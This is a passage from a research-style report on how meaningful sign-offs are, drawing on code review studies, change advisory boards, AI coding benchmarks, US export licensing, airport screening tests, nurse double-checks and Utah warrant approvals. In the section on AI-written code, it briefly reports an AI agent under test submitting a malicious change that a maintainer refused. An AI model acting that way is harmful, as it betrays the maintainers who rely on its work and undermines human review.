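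The 14% is a share of comments. The share of defects that reviewers caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many defects the changes contained. The sample also came only from discussions with at least two comments, so it excluded every change that a reviewer approved without commenting.

The main obstacle seems to be understanding the code. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that working out the reason for a change was the hardest part, and programmers rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly described as deeper and more detailed. In the earlier model of what a signer gains by looking, knowing the code makes a review quicker and more likely to reveal a fault.

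Code review also has benefits even when it finds no faults. Programmers said it spreads knowledge of the code and keeps the team aware of changes. One manager thought that having to explain code to colleagues improved it, and that this mattered more than the result of the review. A programmer who expects questions has a reason to prepare, as does a police officer who expects a judge to read the affidavit.

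### Does careful review mean fewer defects later?

McIntosh and colleagues looked instead at the defects that remained in released software. They studied four releases of three open-source programs: Qt, which developers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They divided each program into components and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release.

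Their figures allow a simple comparison between components in which every change had a review and components in which some changes had none.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
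| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK they had more, which suggests that something other than review, perhaps how heavily programmers were changing each component, accounts for some of these differences. McIntosh and colleagues therefore adjusted for features such as a component's size, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors. After this adjustment, the share of changes that were reviewed helped explain later defects in two of the four releases.

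They then looked at how much reviewers took part, using only the components with full review. VTK had too few of these to include. They measured three signs of lax review:

- **Self-approval**, where only the author approved the change.
- **Haste**, where approval came faster than 200 lines of code per hour after the upload.
- **Silence**, where no other team member left a comment.

Review without discussion was associated with more defects in all three remaining releases, but self-approval and haste were each associated with more defects in only one. In the most striking estimate, a typical component of Qt 5.0.0 would have five extra defects if at least 84% of its changes had been approved by their own authors alone. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers rounded every positive fraction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of "one defect" could mean barely more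 than zero. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, a follow-up by the same team (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also linked reviewers' expertise to better software.

These results did not hold up well when Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and applied it to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied from release to release and depended heavily on which other measures were in the model. Models with no review measures fitted the data at least as well. A component's past defects, its size and who had worked on it did predict later defects reliably. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones did.

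A further analysis suggested that lack of discussion had looked harmful because changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects, and such files go on having defects. McIntosh and colleagues had noticed something similar in Qt, where several components that supported an older version had over 90% of their changes approved without discussion. The team may have lost interest in that code, in which case neglect could have caused both the lack of discussion and the defects.

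None of this shows that review is useless. Nearly every change in the Qt releases had some review, so there was little unreviewed code to compare. Reviewers may also look hardest at the riskiest code, which would hide any benefit. McIntosh and colleagues cite stronger evidence from student projects, where code quality improved after design and code reviews were introduced. However, students' programs are much smaller than Qt, and formal inspections require more work from reviewers than clicking to approve a change in Gerrit.

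Nobody can combine these studies into a catch rate, because Bacchelli and Bird sampled the faults that reviewers noticed at Microsoft, while McIntosh and colleagues counted the faults that got through in other programs. Even very large records may not provide one. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, 12 interviews and 44 survey responses, but it examines why and how developers review code and how satisfied they are with the process.

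### Long changes and silent approvals

The limit of 200 lines per hour comes from earlier research, which found that developers who reviewed faster tended to produce worse software. At that rate, a change of 1,000 lines takes five hours to review, or a working week for a programmer who sets aside an hour a day.

Length alone need not discourage a reviewer. A 400-line change takes twice as long to read as a 200-line one, but if faults are spread evenly, it is also about twice as likely to contain one. But if the reviewer has only a fixed amount of time, or if the parts of the change affect each other in ways that are hard to follow, she may examine the first few files and approve the rest on trust.

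A hasty approval is better evidence of a ceremonial review than an approval without comments. McIntosh and colleagues timed each review from when the author uploaded the change, so a reviewer who opened it the next day and approved it within a minute would not count as hasty. Their measure therefore misses many rushed reviews, but it rarely mislabels a careful one as hasty. A lack of comments is much more ambiguous, since a reviewer who has read a sound change carefully may have nothing to say. Requiring a comment with every approval would probably produce more remarks about formatting.

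### Colleagues and outside boards

Many organisations add another approval before a change goes live. A change advisory board, usually made up of managers and specialists from outside the team, decides which proposed changes may proceed. Some organisations set up a board to satisfy a regulation, and others after a run of failures.

The best-known evidence on these boards comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA), which surveys people in the software industry about their own organisations and looks for practices that go with better results. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the main finding from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim that used the surveys from 2014 to 2017. Organisations that required external approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and took longer to restore service after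 a failure. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure, was no lower.

*Streamlining change approval* reports that DORA's 2019 research similarly found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with lower change fail rates. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. But this research counts speed as part of performance, and waiting for a board slows delivery almost by definition. The change fail rate is a much better indication of whether boards catch faults.

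That result has weaknesses too, because people who answer a survey may not know their organisation's true failure rate. And if organisations with unreliable software are more likely to set up a board, their boards could be preventing failures even though their records are no better than everyone else's. These surveys are therefore good evidence that external approval doesn't bring a large and obvious improvement, but they can't show what would happen if a particular bank abolished its board.

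Boards may also cause some of the failures they are meant to prevent. DORA argues that slow approval leads teams to release their work in larger batches, which do more damage when something goes wrong, and says its data support this. Adding another approval after each failure could therefore make the next one worse.

British banks and other financial firms seem to refuse few changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes, in which boards approved over 90% of the major ones. Some firms' boards rejected none in all of 2019. As with Utah's judges, a high approval rate could mean that requesters prepare well. Good preparation seems less likely to explain a full year without a rejection, although these boards may have sent some changes back for more work without recording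 a rejection.

A colleague who will maintain the code has several advantages over a board. She probably knows the files already, she can ask the author what the change is for, and she may have to deal with any fault she misses. A board member has to rely largely on the requester's description. DORA also says that people so far removed from a change may not understand its implications. But colleagues who review each other's work every day have a reason to be lenient. No study here compares a colleague and a board on the same faulty changes, so the colleague's advantage is an inference from what reviewers say about familiar code and from the boards' poor results.

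Many regulations require only that someone other than the author approve a change. DORA recommends meeting this requirement through review by colleagues, backed by automatic tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Boards would advise on the process and on major business decisions. Forrester's *The New Change Management* supports this role for boards, as it found no relationship between sending every change to a board and the rate of failures. But it also found a strong link between effective change management and more reliable service, so the mistake may be treating trivial and dangerous changes alike.

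### Code written by AI

AI agents can now write a change, test it and submit it for review. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe AI-generated code as becoming the main way software reaches its users. Reviewers therefore need to know how often they should reject it.

Passing automatic tests does not make code good enough to merge. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems in open-source programs, and automatic tests grade the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, judge solutions that had passed. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to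 late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would. A few rounds of ordinary review might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable.

Newer models have been tested against stricter standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such systems. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They set criteria for correctness and design, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Other solutions earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

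Claude Opus 5.5 came first at the launch in October 2026 with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. The next month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

Fable's score combines outright failures with solutions that were acceptable but imperfect, so maintainers would not necessarily refuse the other half of its changes. If the score is a simple average over all attempts, at least 49.1% of Fable's solutions must have passed every blocking criterion, because none can score more than 100%. The share that failed at least one is therefore at most 50.9%, and could be much lower. The tasks are also deliberately hard, with instructions that omit many details, so models should do better on everyday changes. Even so, a reviewer who approved everything the best models produced on tasks like these would probably let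 through many changes that a maintainer should refuse.

Some of these faults would be hard to see in an ordinary review. One of Cognition's criteria is whether the agent fixes every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. The changed lines may contain a correct fix but not show that the same bug remains in another file. A reviewer who knows the program might think to look there, but someone who reads only the changed lines almost certainly won't.

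Human reviewers also miss faults in human code. When Cognition checked the solutions that the open-source projects had originally adopted, it often found subtle cases that the code did not handle. An AI agent working on the audit found a security vulnerability in one solution, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people had confirmed it. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the project's original change in 80% of the tasks, though Cognition may have altered some solutions for reasons other than faults.

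METR and Cognition assessed the code but did not measure how closely reviewers examine it in daily work. Reviewers may scrutinize code from agents less, because agents can submit more changes than anyone has time to read, and because reviewers may trust code that looks tidy and passes its tests. Reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's study often talked to the author when they didn't understand a change, but a programmer who submits an agent's work may not be able to explain it. These are inferences from older research, and suspicion of AI could equally make some reviewers more careful. Human review can still stop serious harm, as it did in 2026 when a maintainer refused a malicious change from an AI agent under test (*Incident Report*, UK AI Security Institute).

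A reviewer of a finished change can at least see all of it together with its test results, while a developer approving an agent's commands one by one cannot. Researchers could test whether reviewers look less closely when the author is an AI. They could give reviewers the same changes, some with planted faults, and label them at random as written by a person or by an agent. Any difference in the share of faults caught would then come from the label. The researchers would also have to vary the number and length of the changes, because a reviewer who is just as suspicious of an agent as of a colleague may still run out of time.

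## Who can say no to a controlled export?

An exporter's compliance officer can refuse to apply for a licence to sell sensitive goods abroad, and several US government departments can object to granting one. But both work mainly from documents, and officials rarely visit a buyer before deciding. The government denied only 2% of applications in 2023, though it returned many more without a decision. By 2026 exporters were complaining that some applications had been waiting for more than a year.

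Unlike a code reviewer, who can read the whole change, an export official has to predict what a foreign company will do with a product and who else might get hold of it.

### The signatures behind one shipment

Suppose an American company wants to sell advanced AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The company must first classify the chips by finding the entry on the government's control list that describes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* explains that exporters classify their own products but can ask for an official ruling, which took 201 days on average that year. A company that wrongly concludes it needs no licence may never submit an application for anyone to review.

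Chip exports to Malaysia generally need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries with a higher risk of diversion, which means goods reaching someone the government did not approve. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

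The exporter's compliance officer then looks into the buyer. The November rule requires chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns them. The buyer may also have to sign an end-use statement, a promise about how it will use the goods. The Bureau keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies it has been unable to vet. These companies must sign a statement even for goods that need no licence, agreeing to follow US export rules and to accept an end-use check, in which officials verify that a buyer is genuine or is using the goods as agreed.

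The next step is the licence. The Bureau circulates the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each can recommend approving it, denying it or returning it undecided. Each department has 30 days to answer, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Disagreements go to a joint Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. In 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 of them went to the senior committee. An end-use check can take place before the Bureau decides or after the goods have shipped.

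These roles suggest roughly what each signer can verify.

| Signer | Can check | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Person who classifies the product | Its technical specifications | Nearly everything about the buyer |
| Exporter's compliance officer | Orders, correspondence and ownership records | What the buyer does after delivery |
| Buyer | Its own plans | What its own customers will do |
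| Government reviewers | The application, intelligence and earlier licences | Much of the exporter's description |
| Official making an end-use check | The premises and the goods on the day | What happens after the visit |

The buyer knows most about how it will use the goods, but it also wants them, so its statement is weak evidence. The consent to a visit in that statement is probably more useful than the promise about use.

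### The employee who may refuse to sign

The State Department runs a separate system for weapons. Under its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), the employee who signs an application must be an "empowered official". The official must work directly for the applicant or a subsidiary, hold a position with authority over policy or management, and be authorized in writing to sign. They must also understand the export laws and the criminal and civil penalties for breaking them.

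The official must have independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, verify that it is legal and that the application is accurate, and refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". A junior clerk who signs whatever the sales department sends therefore doesn't meet the definition.

If the company honours it, protection from retaliation should give the official more reason to examine a request, because refusing would be less risky. But the company still sets the official's pay and decides on promotions, and it may be hard to prove that someone was denied a promotion because of a refusal two years earlier.

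The definition also gives the official authority to investigate but doesn't say how much they must investigate. Another part of the regulations partly makes up for this by treating awareness of a high probability as a form of knowledge, and by allowing that awareness to be inferred from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". An official who signs without checking, to avoid finding out, may therefore be in as much trouble as one who knew.

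The wording can't show whether any of this works in practice. Researchers would need to know how often empowered officials refuse, what happens to the sale afterwards, and whether those who refuse keep their jobs as long as those who don't.

### What a 2% denial rate means

In fiscal year 2023 the Bureau processed 37,943 applications. It approved 85%, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. As CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out, the approval rate depends on whether it includes the returned applications. Leaving them out raises the 2023 figure from 85% to 98%.

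A returned application works as a temporary refusal, since it doesn't permit the export. Often the exporter has just left something out. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) reports that the State Department held back about 28% of applications for arms exports to South Korea. The department returned nearly all of those because they were incomplete or it needed more information, and denied only three.

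The denial rate would also be low if exporters rarely applied for licences they wouldn't get. The Bureau publishes a review policy for each kind of export, so a company can see the likely outcome before it applies. For weapons, a company can ask the State Department for a non-binding opinion on whether it would approve a sale. Suppose exporters consider 1,000 sales, 100 of which the government would want to stop. If they drop 90 of those after reading the policy, officials receive 910 applications, including 10 bad ones. If officials catch 9 of the 10, they deny about 1% of applications, but the system has stopped 99 of the 100 bad sales.

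Those numbers are invented, and exporters are not always so easily put off. In 2021 the Bureau decided applications worth nearly $560 billion that involved Chinese companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties that generally can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. A summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) says it denied, revoked or returned more than $337 billion of these and approved $222 billion. By value, then, it approved about 40%, so reviewers were turning down far more in a high-risk group than the overall rate would suggest. (Companies don't necessarily ship everything a licence allows. US exports under all of the Bureau's licences came to only $8.5 billion in fiscal 2023.)

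The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, issued under President Trump, accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications during the same period, citing over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List. It contrasts them with 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Spread evenly over Biden's four years, 2,100 would be about 390 every nine months, so the fall is still enormous. But this is mainly evidence of a stricter policy, because an official can refuse every application involving a blacklisted company without reading it, just as an official can approve them all unread.

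An inspector general's audit, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises in *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, comes closer to testing the reviewers' work. The auditors examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that the Bureau approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that broke the rules. If they chose the 76 at random, the true share of improper approvals was probably below 4%, which still allows for as many as 700. The audit tested whether officials followed the rules, and a licence can pass that test even if the buyer lied.

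### Missing information and missing conditions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found more serious problems in how the departments work together. GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025) describes reviewers who couldn't easily see what the Bureau knew about a buyer. The Bureau keeps its reports on foreign parties' reliability on a classified website that few people at the Defense and Energy Departments can open. Energy officials said they don't always know a report exists, so they may not know to ask for it.

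Some reviewers recommend denial to start the dispute process, because everyone involved then receives more information. Some of the objections on record are therefore attempts to get that information.

Reviewers often agree to a sale only on certain conditions, for example on sending certain technologies to China. Defense officials said the Bureau had removed conditions from seven licences without consulting them, after the Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions. The Bureau accepted that it had done so for five. It said the conditions on three of these repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those on the other two concerned goods or uses irrelevant to the sale. It told GAO that it had ultimately imposed conditions on the remaining two of the seven.

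Removing those conditions did little harm if the Bureau was right, but a department that agreed to a sale only on certain terms had not agreed to the licence the Bureau issued. The Bureau also didn't tell the reviewers. Defense officials found out while looking up earlier licences as precedents for new applications, so there may be other cases that nobody has noticed.

The Bureau said it had agreed in 2023 to take disputed conditions to the other departments instead of removing them. GAO doubted that this would be enough, since the conditions in the seven cases had already been through the dispute process. It recommended that the Bureau consult the other departments before changing any conditions, and the Commerce Department accepted the recommendation.

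GAO also found that the Bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce. The Bureau's licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of applications it processed annually rose by 53%. Reviewers probably had less time for each application, but one can't calculate how much time they spent because those positions cover other work too.

### Who visits the buyer?

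The Bureau carried out 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, or about one for every 21 licences it approved. That ratio overstates the coverage, because one licence can cover many shipments. American companies made 181,114 shipments of a single class of military items that year, some under licences and some under other authorisations. Even if every check had covered one shipment in that class, officials would have checked fewer than one in 100 of them.

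Most visits also come too late to stop the sale. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place before the goods shipped. The Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one advance check for every 565 applications. A later visit can still catch a dishonest buyer and affect its next order. It may also deter buyers who know they could be visited.

For some firearms exports, the person who does the check may have a conflict of interest. GAO's *Improvements Needed in Licensing and Monitoring of Firearms* (2025) reports that the Bureau has no dedicated staff for these checks in regions where firearms are most likely to be diverted. It sometimes relies on the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. An employee there might introduce an American company to a foreign gun distributor and later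 have to inspect that distributor. GAO found no guidance on keeping these duties separate, but it did not establish that any employee had been lenient with a distributor.

Several State Department bureaus reviewed the same firearms licence applications with no department-wide guidance, and GAO found that their work was inconsistent and sometimes duplicated. The earlier model predicts that reviewers in this position will rely on each other, though GAO didn't test whether they did.

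Visits do find problems. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that fewer than a third of the end-use cases the State Department closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. If officials mostly visit buyers they already suspect, the share for all arms exports would be lower.

### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

Applications took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. The Bureau reports averages of 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, despite a 43-day government shutdown late that year. It calls this expeditious because the legal benchmark is 90 days. The U.S. Code also contains a non-binding statement that the government should generally finish within 30 days.

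Exporters describe much longer delays. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an industry survey by the US-China Business Council, found that some companies had applications pending for one to two years. In the survey, 56% said comparable licences took one to three months before the current administration. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association's members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. These companies want faster approvals and may be more likely to answer a survey when they are angry, but their accounts don't contradict the official average.

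The Bureau's average covers only the applications it has finished. Suppose an office decides 90 easy applications in 50 days each and leaves 10 hard ones undecided. Its average is 50 days. If it then decides the other 10 after 500 days each, the average for all 100 rises to 95 days. A growing backlog can therefore leave the average almost unchanged for a long time. The number of applications processed fell by about 20% between 2023 and 2025, which could mean that more were waiting or that fewer arrived.

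Some critics blame licensing delays on close review by the Bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited press reports that Kessler was holding up applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents. She asked whether he was reviewing applications personally and, if so, when. The letter doesn't establish how many he had reviewed. It also cites a loss of about 20% of the Commerce Department's staff, which could slow licensing regardless of Kessler's reviews.

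By the Bureau's figures, nearly all of the increase Warren cited, from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, had happened by 2024, before Kessler took over. The applications that have been waiting for a year or more, which the average leaves out, are better evidence against the current leadership.

One senior official can't examine every application. An official who spent 2,000 hours a year on nothing else would have about four minutes for each of 30,500 applications. They could skim, as many of the Utah judges did with warrants, or read properly and let the rest pile up. Reading only the riskiest applications would avoid the problem, provided the others didn't have to wait for the same official.

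It is also unclear whether the longer waits led to better decisions. The Bureau's 2025 report gives no overall approval or denial rates, and an application can sit for a year without anyone reading it. Long delays might deter honest exporters, who have customers waiting, more than dishonest ones.

The Bureau has put more emphasis on punishment, reporting about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Heavier penalties raise the exporter's loss from a bad sale, so they should give companies more reason to check their buyers, but a penalty comes after the goods have shipped. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Bureau as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry, although it answered more phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025 than the year before.

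### When lawful exports go astray

Goods can reach people who shouldn't have them even when the government has approved the sale. The Commerce Department tightened its firearms rules in April 2024 after finding several cases in which people had diverted or misused legally exported guns, including one used in a political assassination.

The evidence on AI chips is less settled. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau calls this the largest chip-smuggling case ever, but no court has yet decided whether the charges are true. In its account, the Bureau also doesn't say whether the paperwork for the sales was in order.

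Commerce Department investigators also began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2024 over suspicions that it was routing Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials and that no charges are public. Neither case is yet a documented example of AI chips being diverted with valid approvals. Even so, Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive has brought chip controls under scrutiny again.

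AI chips also raise a problem that guns don't, because somebody in another country can use them remotely. The data centre in Malaysia could keep every chip where the licence requires and rent the computing power to a company in China. An official counting the chips would find nothing wrong. The November rule therefore restricts exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries, and it requires the centres to investigate their customers. Data-centre operators now do much of the checking, and they lose business when they refuse a customer.

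## Which features kept scrutiny real?

The best-supported way to keep a sign-off meaningful is to require an active response from the approver. In trials, patients understood more when they had to explain an operation, and website visitors mostly stopped agreeing to tracking when the consent boxes were no longer pre-ticked. Planted test cases also help approvers catch more faults, but mainly faults that resemble the planted ones. A second approver seems to help much less than expected, and most other features are supported only by observation or inference.

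### The five cases compared

In the table, "trial" means researchers assigned people to have the feature or not. "Observation" means they recorded what happened without assigning anyone. "Inference" means the feature probably matters, given how the sign-off works, but nobody measured its effect. "None" means the studies already described for that case provide no evidence about the feature, though other studies might.

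| Feature | Surgical checklist | Consent form | Cookie banner | Code review | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few requests | None | Observation: not enough alone | Trial: no effect found | None | Inference |
| Information independent of the requester | None | None | None | Inference | Observation: reviewers lack it |
| Enough time | None | Observation: helps | None | Observation: mixed | None |
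| Competence | Observation: mixed | Trial: helps | Inference | Observation: helps | Inference |
| Protected power to refuse | Inference | Inference | Trial: helps | None | Inference |
| Active response | Inference | Trial: helps | Trial: helps | Observation: mixed | None |
| Measurement by someone other than the signer | Observation: may help | None | None | None | Inference |
| Consequences for the signer | None | Observation: not enough alone | Inference | Inference | Inference |

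Some active responses prove more than others. An unticked box ensures only that someone who does nothing hasn't agreed, and a visitor can still click "accept" without reading anything. A patient can't explain an operation without having followed at least some of what the surgeon said. A useful test of any required response is therefore whether someone who had never seen the request could give it. They could give a signature, and they could also write a compulsory comment on a code change, since "looks fine" fits every change.

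The trial evidence on the power to refuse comes from cookie banners, where hiding the reject button cut rejections by about two-thirds. Unlike a visitor who refuses cookies, an employee who refuses a sale has to face other people afterwards, and none of the studies followed what happened to such employees.

Receiving few requests isn't enough to make people read them. Patients rarely have to consent to surgery, yet in the Polish trial, two-thirds of those who received no encouragement didn't read the whole form. These patients were also the people at risk, so knowing that the signer will suffer from a mistake isn't enough either.

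These five sign-offs are a poor sample because they are well known. Researchers and journalists tend to write about a procedure when it fails visibly or when somebody makes large claims for it, not when a bank clerk quietly stops bad payments for twenty years. The table therefore can't show how common ceremonial approval is, and a feature that looks weak here may work well in places nobody has examined.

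### Planted threats at the airport

Many airports test their baggage screeners continuously with a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

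Planting targets might improve detection as well as measure it, because people miss rare targets more often and planting makes them less rare. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't. The airports were not randomly assigned, though, and much of the performance data is classified.

Their own laboratory experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. In one, 81 students looked for two rare letters, and adding planted targets raised the share they found from 68.7% to 74.4%. About three-quarters of the gain went to the letter used for 80% of the planted targets, and the other letter's smaller gain could have been chance. In another experiment, a letter that was never planted became no easier to find. Eye tracking suggested a possible reason, since students looked first at shapes resembling the usual planted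 letter but didn't inspect more of the display when it might contain a planted target. A code reviewer tested only with planted arithmetic mistakes might likewise get better at finding those but not security holes.

Screeners' scores on planted images partly predict how well they catch real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a catch rate of 79% to about 85%.

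Screeners did better on the planted images than on the covert tests, so a 90% score on planted images doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that about one in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images and estimated that removing the badly aligned ones would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Fake-looking images therefore make the measurement less accurate, but they aren't a reason to abandon it.

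A larger obstacle to using planted cases elsewhere is the number required. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each screener had to see before differences in scores reflected ability more than luck. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences in ability. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because by then nearly all screeners scored highly and differed little.

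Few other approvers see enough requests to be assessed individually this way. Utah's judges reviewed an average of 281 warrant applications each over almost three years. If 2.9% of those had been planted, as at the airport, each judge would have received about eight fake applications, far too few to assess that judge. Judges across the state would have received about 970, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within a few percentage points. Courts, licensing offices and hospitals could therefore use planted cases to test how well their sign-off works overall, even where they can't use them to rank individual signers.

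### A second nurse

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might ask "ten millilitres, agreed?" and the second confirms it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, notes that routine practice ranges between the two and that a completed record doesn't show which kind of check took place.

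*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors that would have reached patients. An independent colleague who caught 80% of them, as in the earlier model of two approvers, would have cut the rate to about 0.6 per 1,000.

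The model also predicted that two people who rely on each other could catch fewer faults than one person working alone. The nurses, however, had lower error rates in pairs than alone. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* likewise associated double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. Neither result shows how much of the shortfall comes from nurses trusting each other and how much from errors that are hard for anyone to see.

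The intensive care paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates at all. Most of the comparisons in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it. Better studies might not settle the question unless they record how nurses do the check. The case for independence is therefore still an inference, though a strong one. Someone who has just heard the answer can agree without doing the calculation, just as someone can sign a form without checking it.

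Independent checking also takes more work. The review of nurses' adherence lists ordinary obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check isn't necessary. A hospital that demands independent checks for every medicine without providing more staff will probably get primed ones.

### Three minutes and one side of the story

Competence and the power to refuse were evidently not enough to make Utah's judges read warrant applications carefully. About 93% had law degrees, they could refuse any warrant, and they ran unopposed in elections that they almost always won. Yet they eventually approved over 98% of applications, with a median review time of three minutes.

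*Unwarranted Warrants?*, the Utah study by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, reports almost no correlation between the length of an affidavit and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). After adjusting for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, the researchers found that each additional 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. That pace is two and a half times the average adult's reading speed of 238 words a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts.

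A judge issued another warrant in 39 seconds. The officer had entered "a rose gold iPhone" where the form asked for the place to be searched, and the warrant repeated the description without naming the phone's owner. Read literally, it let police seize anyone's rose gold iPhone. The system fills in most of the warrant from the officer's form, so the judge could issue it without writing anything.

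Refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes, compared with less than three for approvals. In principle refusals should be quicker, because a judge can reject an application over one missing element but must check every element to approve it. The researchers infer that judges start by expecting to approve and slow down only if something looks wrong. Part of the gap may also come from the system, which makes approval easier by requiring judges to give reasons only when they refuse.

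Judges also differed within a single district. Some approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%, and some took seven times as long as others. Judges take turns on duty, so they should see broadly similar applications over time. Large gaps in approval rates therefore suggest that the outcome depends partly on who is on duty. Any organisation whose approvers share a queue can easily make this comparison, though it won't show which approver is right.

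More time does not always mean more scrutiny. Judges who had been defence lawyers reviewed warrant applications over two minutes faster than other judges, perhaps because they knew where warrants usually fail. Judges also took about 13 seconds less per application for every year they had served, which could reflect skill or habituation.

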